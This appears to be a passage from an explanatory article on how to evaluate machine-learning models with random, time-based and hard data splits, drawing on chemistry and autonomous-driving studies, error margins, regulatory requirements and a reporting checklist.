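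The effect of the split also depends on the property being predicted. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), moving from a random to a scaffold split raised one model's error by 38% for solubility and 83% for the energy released when a molecule enters water. The error rose by only 4% for lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water. The paper suggests that lipophilicity depends mainly on small local parts of a molecule, which recur in many molecular families.

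A harder split doesn't always change the ranking, either. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) compared methods for choosing which molecules to test against HIV. All of them did worse on a scaffold split than on a random split, but the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.964, where 1 would mean the same order.

### What chemists made next

A time split trains a model on the molecules a laboratory tested first and scores it on later ones. This imitates how chemists would use the model. Sheridan (2013) compared several ways of choosing test molecules and found that the accuracy from a time split came closest to the accuracy of real predictions about future molecules. Li and colleagues add that, in Sheridan's results, splits with test molecules very unlike the training molecules underestimated this accuracy.

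Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPD*, found much the same in 138 datasets from drug projects at Novartis. Random splits usually overestimated the score on the latest 20% of molecules, while "neighbour" splits, which hold out the molecules with the fewest close relatives, tended to underestimate it. This happens because chemists design new molecules from what they learned about earlier ones, so the later molecules are neither a random sample nor a set of unusual molecules. They tend to be larger and harder to make than the earlier ones, and they often resemble one another.

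In some projects, however, the neighbour split was also too optimistic, including some where the model predicted later molecules fairly well. A developer therefore can't assume that real performance will be at least as good as the score on a hard split. The results of Søgaard and colleagues' swapped-word task also support this conclusion.

Splitting data by date doesn't by itself make a test realistic. *Beyond the hype* tested models on ChEMBL, a public collection of published measurements, using data from before 2013 for training and later data for testing. The average correlation between predicted and true classes was 0.18, compared with 0.49 under a random split. But ChEMBL combines work from many laboratories, and Landrum and colleagues point out that its later molecules often weren't designed from the earlier ones. The drop may therefore be a poor estimate of what one laboratory would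 see within a single project.

Many public datasets have no usable dates, so Landrum and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for splits with the typical features of a real time split, such as larger molecules in the test set. Scores on these splits were generally closer to the real time-split scores than random-split scores were, though still mostly too high. Averaging the random-split and neighbour-split scores also came closer than either did alone. Landrum and colleagues did not pursue averaging because it has no statistical justification, and it would fail whenever the two scores are both too high or both too low.

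Once chemists use a model to decide what to make, its predictions change which molecules they make next. Even a split by actual date can't reproduce this effect, because its data were recorded before the model was introduced.

### From one driving dataset to another

For trajectory prediction, the closest substitute for new data is a dataset recorded by another organisation. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo data, then did the reverse. They first converted both datasets to a common format, in which a model receives five seconds of movement and predicts the next 4.1 seconds. The table gives the average displacement error of EP-Q, their small model, when it predicts a single path.

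| Training data | Error on Argoverse 2 | Error on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.161 m | 1.139 m |
| Waymo | 1.464 m | 0.821 m |

The ordinary validation score predicted error on the other dataset well for the model trained on Argoverse 2, but very poorly for the model trained on Waymo. The Argoverse 2 model's error was 0.022 metres lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2, while the Waymo model's error was 0.643 metres (78%) higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo. This surprised Yao and colleagues, who had expected the larger Waymo dataset to produce more robust models.

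Each column compares the two models on the same test data. On Waymo, the model trained elsewhere was 0.318 metres worse than the one trained on Waymo. On Argoverse 2, the model trained elsewhere was 0.303 metres worse. Changing datasets did about the same harm in both directions, and the rows differ mainly because Argoverse 2 was harder to predict. The forecast in the first row was good only because an easier test happened to offset the loss from changing datasets.

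Yao and colleagues offer two explanations that fit this. Waymo normally gives a model about one second of past movement, and extending that to five may have moved many of the difficult manoeuvres into the model's input. Waymo's recorded positions are also less noisy. The training sets differed in size too, with about 472,000 examples from Waymo and 200,000 from Argoverse 2, so unfamiliar traffic may not account for all of the 0.318 metres.

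The ranking of models also changed. Among models trained on Waymo and allowed six paths, the much larger QCNet had the lowest average error on Waymo, 0.344 metres compared with 0.359 for EP-Q. On Argoverse 2, the average error was 0.611 metres for EP-Q and 0.695 for QCNet. Yao and colleagues had to limit QCNet to the 50 nearest road users and 80 nearest map elements to fit it into memory, which may have contributed to its poor result.

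This experiment shows that an ordinary validation score can be a very poor predictor of performance on another dataset, but it didn't include a hard split for comparison. *SafeShift*, *LongComp* and *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* use hard splits, but their test scenes come from the same Waymo recordings as their training scenes. Researchers could answer the question for driving by training the same models on a random split and a hard split of Waymo, scoring them all on dangerous scenes from Argoverse 2, and checking which split's test scores were closer to the Argoverse 2 scores.

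### Choosing a split by its purpose

In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed four decades of papers on testing language systems and concluded that the choice between random and adversarial tests should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Søgaard also led the earlier comparison and argued there for hard splits when fresh data are unavailable.

A random split is the best choice when new data will resemble the data already collected. For the taxi service that stays in one city, a random division of whole recordings gives an unbiased estimate of the average error on next week's drives, as long as the sensors and traffic stay much the same. Any hard split would measure the error on a different mix of drives from the one the service will encounter. In chemistry, Landrum and colleagues left out the tests that a company runs on molecules from all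 its projects, such as solubility, because those data lack strong trends over time and suit a random split better. If only the mix of cases will change, reweighting the random-split results by group may be enough.

When developers know what will change, they can usually build that change into the test. A company about to enter a new city can hold out each of its current cities in turn, and one worried about ageing data can hold out the most recent months. In a forestry example from *Predicting insect outbreaks using machine learning*, a random split put one method's score 10% above its performance on the held-out data. The paper attributes this gap to observations from the same year appearing in both training and testing.

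Holding out one city at a time also gives a score for each city instead of a single score. Steyerberg notes in *Validation in prediction research* that leaving out parts of a medical dataset in turn measures how much performance varies, rather than its average. If a model does well in five cities and badly in the sixth, the spread is more useful than the mean to a company choosing its seventh city. But the spread can't show how the model would handle a change that none of the six cities contains.

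A hard split makes most sense when nobody knows how new data will differ from the training data, or when a particular kind of failure matters more than the average. Its score can be useful even if it doesn't accurately forecast performance on new data. The random forest had a hit rate of 97% on the random split, but the UMAP split showed how much it relied on close relatives of the test molecules. A chemist can then restrict the random forest to familiar families of molecules, or pay for laboratory tests on unfamiliar ones. A driving team can likewise use a hard split by danger to find which scenes to examine and record more of, even if the collision rate on those scenes doesn't match the rate on any real street.

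## What can be claimed from a result on a hard split?

Suppose a driving team holds out 500 dangerous scenes, and its model fails on 50 of them because every path it predicts ends too far from where the road user went. The team can claim that a model trained without such scenes failed on 10% of these 500. It needs further calculation, and usually more data, to estimate how often the model would fail on other dangerous scenes or over a week of ordinary driving. Showing that the car would be safe requires a different kind of test.

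### The margin of error

If the 500 scenes are independent draws from a larger supply of dangerous scenes, the standard error of the failure rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.013

where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of cases. That is 1.3 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.4% to 12.6%. If the team repeated the test on many such sets of scenes, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many scenes.

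The "larger supply" consists of scenes that the same rule would select from the same kind of recordings, so the interval doesn't cover another city or another definition of danger. It also applies to only one trained model, and a second training run could give a somewhat different rate.

Comparisons between models need their own margin of error. Suppose a second model fails on 40 of the same 500 scenes. If the two models had been tested on different scenes, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be 1.8 points. Because they were tested on the same scenes, the difference depends only on the scenes where one model failed and the other didn't. If only the first model failed on 20 scenes and only the second failed on 10, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. The difference is still less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

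Miss rates can differ even between sets that should be equally hard. The random split in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* has validation and test sets of about 6,750 scenarios each, and Navarro and colleagues report a miss rate for Wayformer of 0.385 on one and 0.404 on the other. If the scenarios were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.008, less than half the difference. The difference may still be chance, because it was the largest among five models. Overlapping scenarios could also make the true standard error larger than 0.008. MTR's slightly better miss rate on the most dangerous scenes was a smaller change than Wayformer's, so it shouldn't count as an effect.

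### No failures at all

If the model fails on none of the 500 scenes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. A model with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent cases in a row. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Passing all 500 scenes is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or about one in 170. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 would take 30,000 scenes without a failure, over four times as many as each *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* test set contains. Supporting a claim of fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Liu and Feng's figure, would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

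The standard formula also works badly when there are only a few failures. For two failures in 500, it puts the lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, gives 0.1% to 1.4%.

### Several cases from one recording

Five overlapping scenes from one near miss contain much less information than five separate near misses, because a model that fails on one of them will probably fail on the others. A common correction replaces n with an effective number of cases:

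n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per recording, and ρ is the correlation between failures within a recording, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always occur together. If the 500 scenes come from 100 recordings and ρ is 0.5, they give about as much information as 167 independent scenes. The interval around 10% widens to between 5.4% and 14.6%, and the upper limit after zero failures rises from 0.6% to 1.8%.

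The team can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap. The team draws 100 recordings at random from its 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the failure rate from all the scenes in them. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results gives the margin of error. The bootstrap doesn't work if there were no failures, since every draw would give a failure rate of zero.

Correlated failures can also affect what it means to meet a requirement. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives the example of a camera-based road sign detector that must, among other requirements, correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in ten frames in a row would be about one in ten trillion. But a system that detected 19 signs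 in every frame and never detected a twentieth would also score 95%, assuming that each sign appeared in equally many frames. A test report should therefore include the number of signs that were never detected as well as the share of frames with correct detections.

### From hard cases to ordinary use

To estimate the failure rate in use, the team weights each group's failure rate by how often that group occurs:

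R = Σ s_g · r_g

where s_g is group g's share of use and r_g is its failure rate. If the model fails on 10% of hard cases, which make up 2% of use, and on 1% of everything else, the overall rate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%

The calculation treats all failures as equally bad, which they won't be if the hard cases are near misses.

The same weighting works for average errors. *Beyond ADE and FDE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one prediction model on 9,041 nuScenes samples. The model's final displacement error was 3.81 metres on straight roads, 4.97 on curved roads and 3.89 overall, which implies that about 7% of the samples came from curved roads. On a route where 30% of the samples were on curves, the expected error would be 0.7 × 3.81 + 0.3 × 4.97 = 4.16 metres, assuming the new route's curves are about as difficult as those in nuScenes.

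The shares of hard and ordinary cases have to come from the traffic the car will meet. A split that holds out the top 15% of scenarios contains 15% hard cases by construction, and Waymo's recordings already overrepresent interactions. A team could instead apply the same danger-scoring rule to unselected, ordinary drives and count how many scenes score above the split's cut-off.

Safety requirements often set limits per distance driven rather than per case, so another conversion is needed. Hawkins takes the number of missed stop signs allowed per 1,000 miles and divides it by the number of signs the car is expected to encounter in that distance, which gives a limit per sign. If the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car passed 200 signs in that distance, it could miss at most 0.5% of them.

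### When the frequency is unknown

If the team has no reliable estimate of the share of hard cases, it should report the two failure rates separately and show how the overall rate depends on that share. In the example, the overall rate is 1% plus 9 percentage points times the share of hard cases. It is 1.01% if one case in 1,000 is hard, and 1.9% if one in ten is.

A rough limit on hard cases' share of use may be enough for a decision. If the team can accept an overall failure rate of 1.5%, it only has to show that hard cases make up less than 5.6% of use. Or suppose another model fails on 6% of hard cases and 1.2% of ordinary ones. It has the lower overall failure rate only if hard cases make up more than about 4.8% of use, but a team that considers failures on hard cases more harmful might prefer it anyway.

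### The model that goes into the car

After a hard-split study, the team has little reason to leave 500 dangerous scenes out of training. It will usually retrain on all the data, so the model that goes into the car will not be the one that failed on 10% of those scenes. The study tested the training method by measuring how a model trained that way performs on dangerous scenes when its training data had none.

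The retrained model will often do better on such scenes. Sun and colleagues' weather models forecast the strongest hurricanes much better when their training data included strong storms. But the new training run could also turn out worse, so the 10% isn't a guaranteed upper limit. The team can't check by reusing the 500 scenes, because the model has now trained on them.

A team can test its final model on hard cases if it sets some aside from the beginning. With 2,000 dangerous scenes, it could reserve 500, without splitting any recording between the two sets, and use the other 1,500 for its hard-split studies. It would then train the final model with those 1,500 included and test it once on the reserved 500. This test measures the shipped model's failure rate on dangerous scenes similar to those it was trained on. The hard split remains the only evidence about scenes unlike any in training.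 The drawback of this approach is that the final model is never trained on the reserved scenes.

The model can also change after training, for example when engineers compress it to run on a small computer in a vehicle. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to evaluate both the trained model and the version converted for the target hardware and software on the same test set, and to explain any difference.

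### Tuning against the hard set

A team that sees a poor result on the hard set will change the model and try again, and each attempt is another chance to score well by luck. Suppose the team tries 20 versions that all have a true failure rate of 10% and make errors independently of each other. On 500 scenes, the best version will have a measured failure rate of about 7.5% on average, although nothing has improved. Real versions of one model share many errors, so the effect will usually be smaller. But a team that studies individual failures and fixes them can fit the test set much more closely than luck would.

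EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a poor test result "may invalidate the test data set", which would mean creating a new independent one. A team can replace a test set of ordinary cases with another week of recordings, but dangerous scenes take far longer to collect. With public hard splits, many teams also tune against the same scenes, and nobody knows how many versions of a model failed before the published one.

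### Prediction error and driving

Even a precise result on fresh scenes measures only prediction. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da and colleagues tested whether prediction error reliably indicates how well a car drives. They trained several prediction models on Waymo data and connected them to a planner, a program that chooses the car's own path. The planner drove through 9,059 nuScenes scenarios using six predicted paths for each nearby road user, updated as the scene developed. Da and colleagues scored the driving on collisions, comfort (how jerky the ride was) and efficiency (travel time), and combined these into an overall score.

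The table shows how the driving results correlated with low average displacement error and with ED-Eva, the paper's own measure. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no linear relationship and −1 is a perfect reversal.

| Correlation | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low error and good driving overall | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Low error and efficiency | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
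| Low error and discomfort | +0.18 | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| Low error and collisions | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| High ED-Eva score and good driving overall | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| High ED-Eva score and collisions | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.11 |

The car drove somewhat worse overall in scenes where the prediction error was low. Each correlation compares different scenes using the same prediction model, so it doesn't show that accurate forecasts cause bad driving. In a traffic jam, for instance, everyone is easy to predict and the car makes slow progress. A fairer test of how accuracy affects driving would run a more accurate and a less accurate model through the same scenes and compare the results.

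The result for collisions is more relevant to safety, and prediction error barely correlated with whether a scene ended in one. Collisions may have been too rare for any measure to correlate strongly with them, but a team still couldn't use low error as evidence that the car avoids crashes. Liu and colleagues consider crowded scenes riskier, yet their model's final error was lower in scenes with nine or more road users (3.71 metres) than in scenes with only one (4.67 metres).

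ED-Eva tries to do better by rewarding varied predictions in critical scenes, such as busy junctions, and accurate ones in simpler scenes, such as motorways:

Score = P · D − (1 − P) · E

where P is the estimated probability that the scene is critical, D measures how widely the predicted paths spread, and E is the average displacement error.

ED-Eva's correlations with overall driving, comfort and collisions have the right sign for all three models, but they are weak. Those with overall driving correspond to between 3% and 7% of the variation in driving scores. The correlation with efficiency is close to zero, and has the wrong sign for AutoBot and Wayformer. The formula is also flawed, because the score changes with P even when the predictions are equally good. With a spread of 0.3 and an error of 2 metres, the score is −1.77 when P is 0.1 and 0.07 when P is 0.9. Part of the correlation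 may therefore come from how critical the scenes are rather than from the quality of the predictions. The study is stronger evidence against relying on displacement error than for replacing it with ED-Eva.

A team that wants to make a claim about driving should connect its prediction model to the planner it will use, run both on the hard cases and count the collisions. This requires a simulator, because the other road users in a recording can't respond to what the car does.

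### Simulated danger

Simulation can supply situations that are too rare or too dangerous to record, and it lets researchers change one thing at a time. Hawkins describes adding more and more artificial haze to images until a sign detector no longer meets its accuracy requirement, which shows roughly how much haze the detector can handle. But artificial haze may not reproduce everything that real fog does to a camera, and people are even harder to simulate realistically. Some tests create danger by making a simulated driver behave aggressively towards the car, and Navarro and colleagues point out that a model may then do badly because the movement is implausible rather than because the model is weak. A driver who swerves into traffic with no regard for his own safety is a poor test of how well a model predicts ordinary people. Simulated cases also have no natural frequency, so a 10% failure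 rate on them can't be included in the overall rate without an estimate of how often such events really happen. Researchers should report results on simulated and recorded cases separately.

### What rules and standards require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's purpose. They must have appropriate statistical properties and, as far as the purpose requires, reflect the places, circumstances and behaviour the system will encounter. Developers can meet the quality criteria with individual datasets or a combination of them. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address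 them. Article 10 doesn't mention hard splits or set a minimum number of test cases.

The Act, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market. The definition therefore concerns the system rather than the method that produced it.

These duties don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. Article 10 won't apply directly to cars, because *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) exempts products under listed sector laws, including those on vehicle approval, from most of the Act.

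The main automotive document on AI safety is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization. Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so it instead gives principles for building a safety argument for each project. As Hawkins summarises its requirements, every test case must have pass and fail criteria, and the tests must adequately check the safety requirements across the range of inputs specified for the system. Boundary value analysis is one suitable method for choosing test cases.

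Hawkins' road-sign example goes further than those requirements. People outside the development team create the final test set, and they add extra images taken in extreme weather and lighting. They also include combinations of conditions that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

In its 2024 guidance for aviation, EASA asks for complete and representative test data, ideally from the real world, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of normal flight. Separate robustness checks should include edge cases and out-of-distribution cases. For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the training or validation set. That condition alone wouldn't prevent leakage, because overlapping windows from one recording are different data points. The guidance isn't binding, and EASA published a proposed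 new issue in June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

### A reporting checklist

For the 500 dangerous scenes, a defensible statement would be: "A model trained without these scenes failed on 50 of 500, or 10% (95% interval 5% to 15%, allowing for several scenes per recording)." Readers also need the following information to judge the result:

- **Selection:** the scoring rule, the cut-off and the list of held-out cases, with the date on which the team fixed them. If failures by a tested model helped to choose the cases, the report should name that model.
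- **Independence:** the number of recordings and places behind the test cases, and any overlap with the training data.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of failures, an interval that allows for related cases, and the variation between training runs.
- **Comparison:** the same model's result on ordinary cases and, if the report blames missing training data for the gap, the results of a size-matched control.
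- **Frequency:** how often hard cases occur in use and how the team measured it, or a range of overall rates if nobody knows.
- **Model:** whether the tested model is the one that will ship, and what changed afterwards if not.
- **Attempts:** how many versions the team scored on the hard set before choosing this one.
- **Outcome:** whether the test measured predictions or driving, with simulated cases listed separately.
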